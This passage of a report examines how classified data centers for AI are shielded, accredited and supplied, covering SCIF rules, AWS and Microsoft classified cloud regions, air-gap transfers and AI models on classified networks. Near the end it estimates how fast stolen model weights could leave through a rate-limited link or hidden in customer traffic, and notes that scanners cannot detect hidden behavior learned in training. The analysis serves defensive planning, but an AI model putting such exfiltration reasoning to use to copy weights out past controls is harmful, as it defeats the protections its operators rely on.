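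The requirements for a foil barrier are much lighter. The published specification calls for minimal openings in floors and ceilings. Kellogg writes that it sets no specific RF treatment for openings in the shielding, and that most utilities pass through untreated. Filters add little to a barrier that is open at the floor and ceiling. The CTTA's decision therefore largely determines whether an accelerator hall needs costly treatment where utilities cross the shielding.

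### What changed in 2025

Several sources report that the shielding rules changed in 2025, but they disagree on how. The best account comes from Tessa Dutko, an ODNI security officer who briefed the contractors' advisory committee that May. She said the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center had issued a memorandum in January because older SCIFs no longer protected their contents well enough. Agencies agreed to complete plans by the end of 2025 for every SCIF that did not meet ICD 705, and to carry them out by the end of 2028. Dutko estimated that at least half of all SCIFs had been accredited under earlier rules. Some agencies had little left to do. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, had reported in November 2024 that all 204 of its SCIFs complied.

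On this account, the memorandum enforced an existing standard. Fisher gives the same 2028 deadline but attributes the memorandum to the Director of National Intelligence. Stolley and colleagues at Holland & Knight, by contrast, describe an "overhaul" of ICD 705 itself that made shielding compulsory in walls, ceilings and doors. This is probably wrong, because the directive, published as ODNI's *ICD 705 SCIFs*, leaves the detailed requirements to separate standards, and in May 2025 Dutko described the new versions of those standards as drafts. Contractors were still waiting for the main one in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026). The lawyers may have treated the memorandum and the drafts as a finished revision.

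The 2028 deadline no longer seems to apply across the government. Cushman & Wakefield reports that the memorandum of May 4, 2026, withdrew the compliance plans and left individual programs and sponsors to set their own dates. Fisher does not mention the withdrawal. The texts of both memoranda appear to be unpublished, so the evidence for the withdrawal is this one real estate firm's summary. The withdrawal is plausible, because a contractors' representative told the committee in March that the dates would probably change.

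Davis Construction also writes in its guide that SCIFs must now provide at least 40 dB of attenuation from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. No official text confirms this. The current specification leaves RF protection to the CTTA and gives no such figure for walls, and Dutko did not mention one. The number could come from a draft or from one agency's own rules. Davis Construction also calls third-party testing mandatory, which conflicts with the CIA's practice. A designer should therefore get the required attenuation from the CTTA.

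Some sponsors have stricter rules. Adamo Security reports that in July 2023 the Navy began requiring approved shielding material in all its new and renovated SCIFs, and in others that support Navy missions. The shielding a data hall needs may therefore depend on which agency sponsors it.

The draft most relevant to AI computing is a separate standard for data centers, ICS 705-05. Dutko said that cloud providers had reviewed it and warned that parts of it would be a major challenge. They wanted more freedom to depart from it where they had other protections. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) for March do not mention the draft. ODNI was also trying to make TEMPEST reviews more uniform. In March, Christopher Stolkey of BAE Systems, speaking for contractors, complained that a new risk assessment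 tool seemed to be heading toward rating everything as high risk, which would force companies to tear out and rebuild walls. Contractors would have to pay for much of this work.

### How the shield grows with the hall

The amount of shielding depends on the combined area of the walls, floor and ceiling. The specification requires floors and ceilings to match the walls in resisting forced entry and sound. This rule does not cover radio signals, but fully blocking them also requires shielding on all six sides.

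A square hall with a floor area of 25,000 square feet and a height of 20 feet has sides about 158 feet long. Its four walls cover about 12,600 square feet, and its floor and ceiling add 50,000. The envelope is therefore about 62,600 square feet, or 2.5 square feet for each square foot of floor. A hall of the same height with ten times the floor area has sides of 500 feet. Its walls cover 40,000 square feet and its floor and ceiling 500,000, so it has about 2.2 square feet of envelope per square foot of floor.

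A hall with ten times the floor area needs 8.6 times as much full shielding, so larger halls need only slightly less shielding per unit of floor area. A foil barrier scales much better because it covers only the walls, whose area grows 3.2 times. A full shield therefore covers five times as much area as foil in the smaller hall and 13.5 times as much in the larger one.

Public cost figures are too broad to show the price of this difference. Area Development puts the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot but does not list shielding separately.

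Builders could also shield something smaller than the hall. The next table compares four options, assuming that the 25-megawatt hall has 250 racks of 100 kilowatts, each two feet wide, four feet deep and seven feet high.

| Shielded unit | Shield per square foot of floor | Sets of crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Each rack in the 25,000-square-foot hall | 1.0 square feet | 250 |
| Modules of 12 by 40 feet, 10 feet high, with the same total floor area | 4.2 square feet | 52 |
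| The whole 25,000-square-foot hall | 2.5 square feet | 1, but large |
| A 250,000-square-foot building, 20 feet high | 2.2 square feet | 1, but very large |

Shielded racks, which the SL5 standard also covers, need the least metal in this example because the racks are far apart. With more than one rack per 40 square feet of floor, shielding the whole hall would take less metal. Each rack needs its own filters, coolant connections and tight-fitting door, and opening the door breaks the shield. Switches and storage outside the racks would need separate protection. But a factory can build and test a rack before delivery, and a failed seal exposes one rack rather than the whole hall.

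A shielded hall lets technicians work on open racks without breaking the shield, but it is hard to add later because the metal has to go under the equipment. A shielded building has the same problem on a larger scale. It also encloses offices, loading docks and entrances that may not need shielding, and every outside door has to be part of the shield. Where the fence is far enough away, it may be cheaper to rely on distance to weaken radio waves and treat only the power lines and pipes, though the CTTA would have to agree.

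### Modular data centers

Commercial modular data centers arrive from the factory as finished units, and Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* describes why they are a poor starting point for shielding. Their insulated metal panels are designed for cooling and fast assembly, not for blocking signals or sound. To convert a unit, workers often have to strip out the walls and ceiling, add a shielding layer and soundproofing, and replace the doors. They also need to filter the power lines and fit waveguides in the ducts. They have to shut the unit down during the work and may have to move its computers out.

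A commercial factory may also have used unvetted workers and untraced materials to build the unit, possibly in another country, so the buyer may need to have it searched for hidden listening devices. Armag warns that accreditation is not guaranteed even after all this.

Armag sells purpose-built modular SCIFs and argues that buying one can cost no more than converting a commercial unit, but it gives no prices. It also lists a six-sided shield as a core requirement for every SCIF, although the published specification leaves that decision to the CTTA. Its argument is strongest when a sponsor has already asked for a full shield, because a factory can then join the metal and fit the filters before the computers go in. If the CTTA accepts foil or distance instead, converting a commercial unit costs much less, but there are still doubts about who built it.

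## Top secret and secret cloud regions built by commercial providers

AWS opened the first commercial cloud region for Top Secret data in 2014, under a contract with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). It has since opened three more classified regions. In November 2025 its parent company, Amazon, announced a plan to spend up to $50 billion on AI computing for the US government. Most public information about the classified regions covers contracts and opening dates rather than construction costs.

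### The CIA's contract with Amazon

In June 2012, the CIA asked for bids for Commercial Cloud Services (C2S), a contract to supply cloud computing to the intelligence agencies. It wanted an established provider to install and operate a copy of the provider's public cloud on government premises, with changes where necessary. The Government Accountability Office, which hears protests from companies that lose federal contracts, described these terms in *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), its ruling on a protest from IBM.

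The government therefore supplied the site for the first commercial region. GAO does not say outright who owned the equipment, but the payment terms imply that the provider bought it. The CIA guaranteed a minimum payment, partly so that the winning provider could recover some of its initial infrastructure spending. GAO also does not say whether the CIA used an existing building or built a new one. The contract is a good precedent for letting a company run classified computers inside an agency's perimeter, but much weaker evidence of how fast a company could build and accredit its own site.

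For basic services, the provider ran the networks, storage and servers, and the software that divides a server among several users. The agencies managed their own operating systems, applications and data. They could also buy a fuller service and manage only the applications and data. In both cases the provider operated machines that held Top Secret data, so the region's security presumably depended on the provider's staff as well as on physical barriers.

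The contract required system authorization under ICD 503 and incorporated Amazon's detailed proposal for protecting the system against malicious code. But the CIA scored security only as pass or fail when it chose the winner, and both Amazon and IBM passed. A bidder would have gained nothing in that category by offering more protection than the standard required.

The CIA also insisted on "auto-scaling", where the cloud automatically adds or removes computing power as demand changes. In a public cloud, the provider can draw on machines that thousands of customers share. Only the intelligence agencies can use the machines in an isolated region, so the provider has to install spare capacity in advance and recover the cost of its idle time.

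The contract had a maximum value of $600 million over its base period. According to GAO, the base period was four years of ordering after 270 days of setup, with options for five more years. The CIA would pay a fixed price to set up the service and at least the guaranteed minimum for the first year of use. Beyond that, each agency would order what it needed from a catalog of fixed prices.

### A lawsuit and a nine-month deadline

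The CIA chose Amazon on February 14, 2013, although its bid was $54 million higher than IBM's. IBM protested 12 days later.

The main dispute was over a hypothetical order that the CIA used to compare prices. Bidders had to give a price for processing 100 terabytes of data on clusters of thousands of ordinary computers running continuously for a year. In its final bid, IBM instead priced a single 36-hour run, so the CIA adjusted IBM's price to cover 243 runs, the number that fit in a year. GAO found the comparison unfair because the CIA did not know how long one run would take on Amazon's system, and so couldn't tell whether the two prices covered the same amount of work.

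GAO also objected to a change that the CIA made after choosing Amazon. The original terms required the winner to certify that it would try to keep all the software it supplied free of viruses. The CIA let Amazon limit this promise to software Amazon had developed, although the company also planned to use open-source and other outside software. The exclusion was relevant to security because outside software has to cross an air gap, though the ICD 503 requirements still applied. In June 2013, GAO recommended that the CIA reopen the competition.

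The CIA agreed to do so. Amazon sued, and on October 7 a federal judge ruled in Amazon's favor. In *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2013), the judge concluded that IBM had never had a chance of winning and appeared to have changed its price to create grounds for a protest, which IBM denied. The judge also agreed with the CIA that the virus clause duplicated other requirements.

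The competition and litigation took nearly 16 months, from the request for bids to the court's ruling. Amazon had about nine months (270 days) to reach "initial operating capability", the point at which the first services are ready for use. The CIA stopped work when IBM protested, then let it resume in March 2013, and work was under way again after the October ruling. The legal process probably delayed the work, but the rulings do not show by how much.

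The 270-day deadline was November 11, 2013 if counted from the award, or July 4, 2014 if the count restarted with the ruling. AWS gives only the year of the opening, 2014, which was between 10 and 22 months after the award. Some press accounts date the contract to 2014, which makes the project look faster than it was. AIwire's *AWS Adds ‘Secret’ Region to CIA Cloud* does this, and Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* implies about the same date.

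### Three more regions

AWS opened its next classified region in 2017, this time for Secret data, and later added a second region at each level.

| Region | Contract or announcement | Opening | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret-East | February 14, 2013 (contract) | 2014 | 10 to 22 months |
| AWS Secret Region | November 20, 2017 | November 2017 | None |
| AWS Top Secret-West | Late 2021 | Late 2021 | None |
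| AWS Secret-West | June 10, 2025 | October 22, 2025 | 134 days |

These intervals are a poor measure of how long construction took, because AWS announced the Secret Region and Top Secret-West when they were ready for customers. AWS wrote that Top Secret-West already had its ICD 503 accreditation by then, so construction and accreditation were both complete before the announcement. Neither has a public start date from which to measure its length.

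Secret-West is the only one of the later regions that AWS announced in advance. The Washington Times (2025) reported the plan on June 10, and AWS opened the region on October 22. In June, AWS wrote that the region "will be accredited", so it may still have been waiting for approvals. But 134 days is too short to build the region's several availability zones from the ground up, so construction must have been well advanced or finished when AWS made the announcement.

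The three-to-four-year gaps between openings are also a poor guide to building time, because they probably depend more on when the agencies wanted another region than on how long it took to build one. A company can also start on a new region long before the previous one is full.

The Secret level has easier requirements, but AWS opened a Top Secret region three years before a Secret one, probably because the CIA paid for the first region and the intelligence agencies do much of their work at the Top Secret level. AIwire reported that the Secret Region would be part of the CIA's cloud and would serve the 17 intelligence agencies, as well as contractors with access to Secret networks. The CIA's chief information officer expected it to have the same effect at the Secret level as C2S had at Top Secret.

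The second region at each level mainly guards against the loss of the first. Top Secret-East is in northern Virginia, and AWS has said only that Top Secret-West is more than 1,000 miles away. In AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*, the US Army's chief information officer described Secret-West as a backup site that would protect essential combat applications from disruption.

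The distance between regions affects how they can protect data. Within one region, AWS can copy data synchronously, confirming a change only after both copies exist. Between regions it copies asynchronously, so the second copy arrives a little later. Light takes about 16 milliseconds to travel 1,000 miles through optical fiber and back, and waiting that long to confirm every change would badly slow a busy database. If a whole region fails, the other can take over, but the most recent changes may be missing.

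### Other providers and shared contracts

Microsoft was the second company to reach the Top Secret level. It announced in August 2021 that it had the necessary accreditations, seven years after AWS opened its first Top Secret region. According to Defense One, Microsoft was still AWS's only rival with those accreditations when AWS opened Top Secret-West late that year.

By then, the CIA had already moved beyond a single supplier. In November 2020, it awarded contracts under C2S's successor, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), to AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. Three of the five held a contract for classified cloud services for at least a year without a cloud that could hold Top Secret data. Such a contract lets a provider compete for orders and decide later whether they justify building a region, so it is not evidence that a region exists.

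The Pentagon also chose to use several companies, after canceling an earlier contract meant for one provider. In November 2021 it named AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Google as bidders for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth billions of dollars.

Defense One does not link a sum from either contract to building a particular region. Top Secret-West opened about a year after the CIA awarded C2E, and AWS probably expected to earn money from C2E there. But the region must have been under construction for some time, perhaps since before the award, so it isn't clear that AWS built it because of C2E.

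The agencies had also given providers reason to expect more business. In October 2021, Mike Waschull, the acting chief information officer of the intelligence community, said that officials were looking hard at their own data centers and trying to close them where appropriate in favor of the commercial cloud. A provider that believed this could build before orders arrived. An AI developer with its own training work would depend less on government orders to use its data center's capacity, but it would still need an agency to sponsor the accreditation.

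### Contractors and nuclear weapons data

On June 30, 2026, AWS and its customers announced two services that extended the classified cloud to new users. They did not describe either service as a new region.

The AWS Secret Cloud for Industry lets defense contractors run their own classified workloads. Northrop Grumman was the first to use it. Contractors previously had to build and maintain their own computer systems for such work. The service is meant to cut the time for setting up a Secret environment from months to days, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).

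That figure is a target, and it applies to customers moving into existing data centers. AWS had opened its first Secret region almost nine years earlier, and MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that the contractor service followed several years of work with DISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. A company that wanted its own campus approved would have to go through that lengthy process itself.

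The service is also open only to organizations that the government has cleared for classified work. Amazon set up a fund of up to $20 million to help defense companies start using it. An AI developer with a classified contract could use it too, but could not move its ordinary commercial training there for better protection.

The other service is for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile. NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, created with AWS, for "Secret/Restricted Data". Restricted Data covers information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material, and its legal basis is separate from the executive order that governs other classified information. NNSA says this is the first cloud environment to receive an enterprise authorization for such data. The agency plans to use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis across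 its laboratories and plants. The cloud will also host NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to scientific research.

NNSA did not give the cost or capacity. It described an "environment" rather than a region, and did not say whether AWS had constructed new buildings for it. AWS could have set aside part of an existing Secret region, in which case the main achievement was getting it authorized. The announcement shows that officials responsible for nuclear weapons information will accept a commercial cloud, at least at the Secret level, but it provides no new evidence about how providers build classified data centers.

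AI cloud companies are entering the same market. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, working with the defense contractor Leidos, would run its AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers.

### Amazon's $50 billion plan

Amazon announced its largest government project on November 24, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). The company would invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity in its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. Work would start in 2026. Amazon said the uses would include training models, running them and scientific simulation, and that the sites would have both Nvidia's chips and its own Trainium chips.

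The 1.3 gigawatts of capacity is comparable to that of an AI training campus, and equals 52 of the 25-megawatt accelerator halls used as an example in the discussion of shielding. However, Amazon does not define the figure, which it calls "compute capacity" in one place. That could mean the power available to the computers alone or the supply for the whole site, including cooling.

Not all of the planned 1.3 gigawatts is for classified data. GovCloud, which AWS opened in 2011, is for sensitive but unclassified government data, and Amazon has not said how it will divide the capacity among the three types of region. The announcement is consistent with the Secret and Top Secret regions receiving a tenth of the capacity (130 megawatts, or about five of the example halls) or nine-tenths (1,170 megawatts, or about 47 halls). Citing 1.3 gigawatts as the size of a planned classified cloud therefore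 overstates what Amazon promised, possibly by a factor of ten.

The capacity may also be spread over many sites. Amazon referred to "data centers," plural, and the regions it plans to expand are far apart. Dille of MeriTalk noted that the company did not specify locations or give a detailed construction schedule. A dozen sites of about 100 megawatts each would be useful for running models and smaller training jobs, but they would be a poor precedent for securing a single one-gigawatt campus.

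A later announcement, on August 26, 2026, was clearer about classification. Amazon and Nvidia said they planned to build "AI factories", their term for data centers designed for AI, for the US government. These would include 100,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most often used to train AI models. Amazon reserves the GPUs for federal and national security work "at Impact Level 6 (IL6) and above". DISA's scale ends at Level 6, which covers Secret data, so "above" presumably means Top Secret, and all 100,000 GPUs would then be for classified work.

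If each GPU needed two kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, 100,000 would draw roughly 200 megawatts, or about 15 percent of the 1.3 gigawatts. That could be a lower limit for the classified share, but only if the GPUs belong to the $50 billion plan, and Amazon did not connect the two when it announced them. The government project would also be a modest part of the company's business. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as part of a larger partnership that will add two million GPUs to AWS's data centers worldwide in 2027 and 2028.

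The August announcement gave no site or date for the government's GPUs and still described the project as a plan. By November, AWS was inviting federal agencies, national laboratories, universities and contractors to learn how to reserve capacity in its "supercomputing pods", which it presented as part of the $50 billion investment. The invitation came from the GovCloud team and included universities, which suggests that at least some of the pods will handle unclassified work.

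The invitation to reserve capacity shows that AWS was looking for customers, but neither it nor the August announcement shows that construction had begun. The start of work on the classified part could also be hard to recognize from outside, since an Amazon building site could be for any of the company's customers.

The plan will still give outsiders better evidence than the earlier regions did of how long such projects take, because Amazon announced it before breaking ground. When the first data center opens, the time since the announcement will be the longest it could have taken, unless Amazon had already begun work on that site.

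### What the sums of money measure

The published figures for these projects range from $25 million to tens of billions of dollars, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 2013 | Amazon's guaranteed minimum for the first year of C2S |
| $148 million | 2013 | Amazon's bid for setting up C2S and filling six sets of hypothetical orders |
| $600 million | 2013 | The most that agencies could order in the base period of C2S |
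| "Tens of billions" | 2020 | The possible value of C2E to all five companies over 15 years |
| $10 billion | 2021 | The maximum value of an NSA cloud contract awarded to AWS |
| $50 billion | 2025 | The most that Amazon plans to invest in its government regions, including GovCloud |

None of these figures is the cost of building a classified region. The $600 million that many articles cite for the first region was a ceiling on purchases. It was about four times the CIA's evaluated price for Amazon's bid and 24 times the amount the CIA guaranteed, so the CIA could have spent much less. Whatever it spent paid for electricity, staff, software, repairs and profit as well as the original machines, while the government's premises were a separate cost. AIwire describes the Secret Region as part of the same CIA cloud, so the $600 million may have covered services from two regions.

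The later contracts are even less informative about construction. C2E's value is a forecast for five companies, only some of which had a Top Secret cloud when the contract began. The NSA's $10 billion award was for modernizing its main store of data. After Microsoft protested, GAO recommended in October 2021 that the agency reevaluate both companies' proposals. Each figure is a maximum, so adding them together would also count some work that never took place.

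Contract values give some idea of demand. A provider is unlikely to build a region unless it expects to recover the cost, so total payments over the region's life should exceed the cost of building and running it. But this inference requires knowing the actual payments, and it fails if the provider accepts a loss to win other business. Discounts also make it less reliable. Washington Technology reports that AWS offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits in 2026, which reduce what an agency pays without reducing the provider's costs.

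Amazon's $50 billion is closer to a construction budget because it is the provider's own spending. It appears to cover both the buildings and the computers, and the chips in an AI data center usually cost more than everything else. The announcement does not give separate figures for the buildings and computers, or for the extra walls, guards and shielding that classified data requires. Dividing $50 billion by 1.3 gigawatts would therefore give, at best, a cost per gigawatt for mixed government AI computing, and only if Amazon spends the full amount.

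The $25 million minimum is the figure most directly tied to equipment costs, since the CIA offered it to help the winner recover its initial investment. GAO wrote that it was meant to cover "a portion" of that investment, which suggests that Amazon expected to invest more than $25 million before the region earned anything. But the amount also partly reflects each company's bidding choices. IBM asked for a minimum of $39 million, about twice what the CIA expected to buy from it in the first year, while offering a much lower total price.

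## How an air-gapped region is supplied, updated and used for AI

A classified region goes out of date unless its provider keeps sending in new software, machines and, since 2024, AI models. Each has to cross the air gap by an approved route, and much less can come out than goes in.

### A software update

An update can enter an air-gapped region through a cross-domain solution, a controlled connection between networks with different security levels. AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?* describes two kinds. A one-way transfer device commonly uses a single strand of optical fiber, with a light source at the sending end and only a sensor at the receiving end, so nothing can travel back. A multi-domain data guard can pass data in both directions and checks it against a set of rules.

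AWS has its own transfer service, Diode, which controls the data flowing into its classified regions, according to AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020). The sender puts a file in ordinary cloud storage, and Diode delivers it to the classified region. Companies could use Diode only to supply the US government with data or services. AWS now marks the document as historical, so the details may be out of date.

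The checks depend on the direction. OPSWAT, which sells transfer equipment, scans incoming files for known weaknesses. Its products check outgoing files for classified information, limit which file types may cross and keep a log for auditors. A malicious update that passed the incoming scan would run on the classified network. A strictly one-way link would stop it from sending secrets back by the same route, but not from corrupting data.

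The older method is to carry discs by hand. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, describes years of burning CDs to move data between unclassified and classified networks. In June 2025, DISA announced that it had approval to use an AWS cross-domain system instead. The system connects the unclassified and Secret sides of the agency's "software factory", where developers build and test programs.

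Faults are harder to fix inside the region. An error report may contain secret data that the program was processing, so an engineer without a clearance can't read it. Cleared staff have to reproduce the fault with harmless data or write a description that a reviewer will approve for release.

Cleared US citizens support AWS's Top Secret cloud around the clock, but AWS's public description of that cloud does not explain how it automates building and patching. Part of the method can be inferred from the region's isolation. Most of the engineers who write a cloud service can't log in to the region, so they have to put what they know into scripts that set up the machines, install the service, test it and undo the change if a test fails. Cleared operators can then run the scripts inside. The scripts must be packaged with every component they need, because downloads from the internet will fail.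 A careful provider would also rehearse the installation on an unclassified copy of the region with the internet disconnected.

Approval can take much longer than the transfer, and AWS says it often adds 18 to 24 months. One remedy is to run a new application on a platform that officials have already authorized, so that the assessor only has to examine what the application adds. AWS writes that one such platform, Second Front's Game Warden, cuts the process from years to weeks, but it gives no data, and Second Front is an AWS partner.

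### A new server

The clearest public example of hardware crossing the air gap is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists design nuclear weapons. The laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) describes a year of open research after the machine's inauguration in April 2024, followed by a planned move to a classified network. Starting with open research let staff find early faults and more scientists use the machine before access narrowed.

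It also carried a risk, because a year on a less protected network gives attackers time to alter the firmware, the low-level software stored in a machine's chips. Such changes can survive a disk wipe. The laboratory has not described in its announcements how staff inspected Venado before the move.

Hardware that enters an air-gapped region generally has to stay there. A disk that has held classified data can't go back to its maker for warranty repair, so the operator needs spares on site and a way to destroy failed parts. A provider also can't lend idle classified servers to its public customers and later return them to classified use. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, supercomputers now last about three to five years, down from five or six. If a region's servers have similar lifespans, the operator has to replace all of them every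 few years, even if the region never grows.

### A trained model

A trained model is easier to carry than a server because it is a file. In May 2025, according to Vox, OpenAI staff accompanied by armed guards took the weights of the o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That would fill about 2,900 CDs but fits on one portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link could transfer it in under half an hour.

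The guards protected OpenAI's weights on the road, but once the weights were on Venado, OpenAI had to rely on the laboratory's security. Accounts differ on whether Venado was already on the classified network when the weights were installed. Vox dates the move to that network to August 2025, after the installation, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) implies that the move came first.

Checking a model is also different from checking other software. A scanner can look for malicious code in the model's files, but it can't detect hidden behavior learned in training, so officials have to test the model or trust its developer.

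The model's answers stay on the classified side unless someone reviews them for release. AWS (2025) promised customers of its Top Secret AI service that it would not share their content with model developers, so a developer can't use that content to improve the next version of its model. A copy trained further on secret data would be very hard to release, because someone might be able to extract the secrets from the weights and a reviewer couldn't check for them by inspecting the weights.

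### AI models in classified regions since 2024

Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its isolated Top Secret cloud in May 2024. A Microsoft executive said no major language model had previously run fully separated from the internet (Manson, 2024). The Pentagon could not use the system yet because officials still had to accredit it, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use in top secret cloud* (2024).

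Anthropic's Claude came next, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported in November 2024 that it was available through the defense contractor Palantir's software, which ran on AWS at the Secret level. In January 2025, AWS added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its Top Secret cloud through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) announced the same service for the Secret-East region in November 2025, with a government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Lite.

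The choice of models changed in 2026, after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies that signed agreements on May 1 to put their AI on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. Martin writes that these networks, at "Impact Levels 6 and 7", hold information up to Secret. DISA's published scale stops at Level 6, so "7" is probably an informal name for something higher.

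By September 10, about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified systems that used Claude had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the department's technology chief. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Maven, a military system supplied by Palantir, had switched months earlier and that its users had since worked with ChatGPT and Grok. Michael praised the replacements, but he was a party to the dispute, so his praise is weak evidence of their quality. The speed of the switch is more informative because it shows that the Pentagon could replace a model behind a classified system within months, presumably because much of the surrounding system already had its approvals.

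Google offers an air-gapped version of its cloud that customers can run in their own data centers. Google Cloud says the product is authorized for Secret and Top Secret work and can run Google's Gemini models. This does not show that any agency runs Gemini on it.

Less is public about the chips. AWS (2024) announced Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, in its Secret cloud in August 2024. AWS (2025) added the much smaller L4 the following February. A server with eight L4s has 192 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 1,440 for one with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s. AWS did not say how many of either chip it had installed, or which chips run Claude. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Vox's figure of 3,480 "superchips" for Venado includes 920 that have no GPU.

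### How far the services lag behind

Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, gives approval dates for AI services in Microsoft's clouds. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in US East (N. Virginia)* (2025) gives the date B200 hardware arrived in a public region, and a later notice by AWS (2026) gives the date it arrived in GovCloud.

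| Product | Earlier step | Later step | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | GPT-4 installed, May 2024 | Service authorized, between January and mid-April 2025 | 8 to 11 months |
| Microsoft's OpenAI service | Approved for unclassified government clouds, September 2024 | Approved for Secret, early February 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
| Amazon Bedrock | Top Secret cloud, January 13, 2025 | Secret-East, November 22, 2025 | 10 months |
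| Nvidia B200 servers | Public region, July 23, 2025 | GovCloud (unclassified), May 6, 2026 | 9 months |

These intervals suggest a typical lag of several months to a year, but each measures something slightly different. The first measures the wait for approval after the software was already in place, and it would be shorter if officials had approved the original GPT-4 deployment separately. The last does not involve a classified region. Bedrock reached Top Secret before Secret, so the lag does not simply grow with the level of classification. Demand from a paying agency probably also matters.

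A region can also lag because some services are missing entirely. Microsoft opened its Top Secret cloud with just over 60 services, when its Secret cloud had 73. It did not compare either number with its public catalog. Microsoft's announcement also refers to facilities accredited under ICD 705, which AWS's advertisement does not.

### Running, fine-tuning and training

Most documented use in these regions is inference, which means running a finished model. The model can read a secret file while it answers a question, but its weights do not change. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset and produces an altered copy. Full training starts from random weights and needs far more data and computing power.

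In March 2026, the Pentagon was still planning to train language models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes an MIT Technology Review report that relied on an unnamed defense official. After a trial with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images, companies would train copies of their models in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance.

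Smaller projects may already have gone further. Vox describes the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests as training data for AI at Los Alamos. That could refer to specialized scientific models, while the Pentagon's plan concerns general models from companies such as OpenAI. AWS advertised the H100s in its Secret cloud for both training and running models, so customers may have fine-tuned models there without announcing it.

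There is no known public record of a full training run of a frontier model in a classified region. The known hardware is also small for that purpose. Venado performs about 10 quintillion calculations per second, according to Vox. If it did no other work, a run of 10^26 calculations, a round number for a large model, would take 116 days at that speed and nearly a year at a third of that speed, which is more realistic.

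Amazon's plan for government AI data centers may add more capacity. CoreWeave and Leidos also want to offer AI training in their classified cloud, but Constantin reports that they had not signed definitive agreements by July 2026. Constantin expects the classified part of CoreWeave's business to be tiny, limited less by electricity than by where accredited racks are legally allowed.

### Would isolation slow AI research?

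Frontier training depends on researchers changing their code constantly, bringing in new data and starting experiments from wherever they are, all of which an air gap restricts. Constantin notes that commercial AI clouds are built for this way of working, with large shared regions that customers reach over the open internet.

Checking the code could be the worst bottleneck. If 200 researchers each submit five changes a day and a person spends ten minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take 167 hours a day, the full-time work of 21 people, and every researcher would wait in the queue. Automatic scanning would be much faster but would miss more.

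The volume of data is a smaller problem, at least for text. Thirty trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models learn from, take up about 120 terabytes at four bytes each. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry them in 27 hours. Video takes far more space, and a model can't learn by using live websites inside an air-gapped region.

There is some evidence that restrictions of this kind hinder work. Moving Venado to the secure network cut off several research projects, according to Vox. One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, but an air gap did not cause this difference. The official was comparing Claude with the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, and blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents. An isolated system with those features might be much more productive.

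The main reply is that the air gap can surround only the machines that hold the valuable weights. Researchers could write code, prepare data and test ideas on small models outside it, and send in only jobs that are ready to run. Los Alamos plans a similar division, with one new supercomputer for weapons research and another for less sensitive science. The SL5 standard also uses isolated zones to apply the strictest protection to only part of a site.

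The size of the weights makes them slow to steal over a restricted link. Progress reports from a training run are short, so the operator could limit all data leaving the protected area to, say, one megabit per second. At that rate, a thief would need 185 days to send out two terabytes. This is a guarded link rather than a true air gap, and its protection is incomplete because a thief could compress the weights or settle for part of them. Researchers who study a model's internal workings also need much more output than a progress report, so they would have to work inside the protected area or accept long delays.

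The limit also works only while the model is in training. If a million customers each received 50 tokens per second, the answers would total 200 megabytes per second, and a thief who could hide the weights in that traffic could copy them out in less than three hours. A company that sells access to its model therefore needs another way to protect the copies that serve customers, even if it has isolated the machines that trained the model.

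## Agency-owned sites: Utah, Fort Meade and the nuclear weapons laboratories

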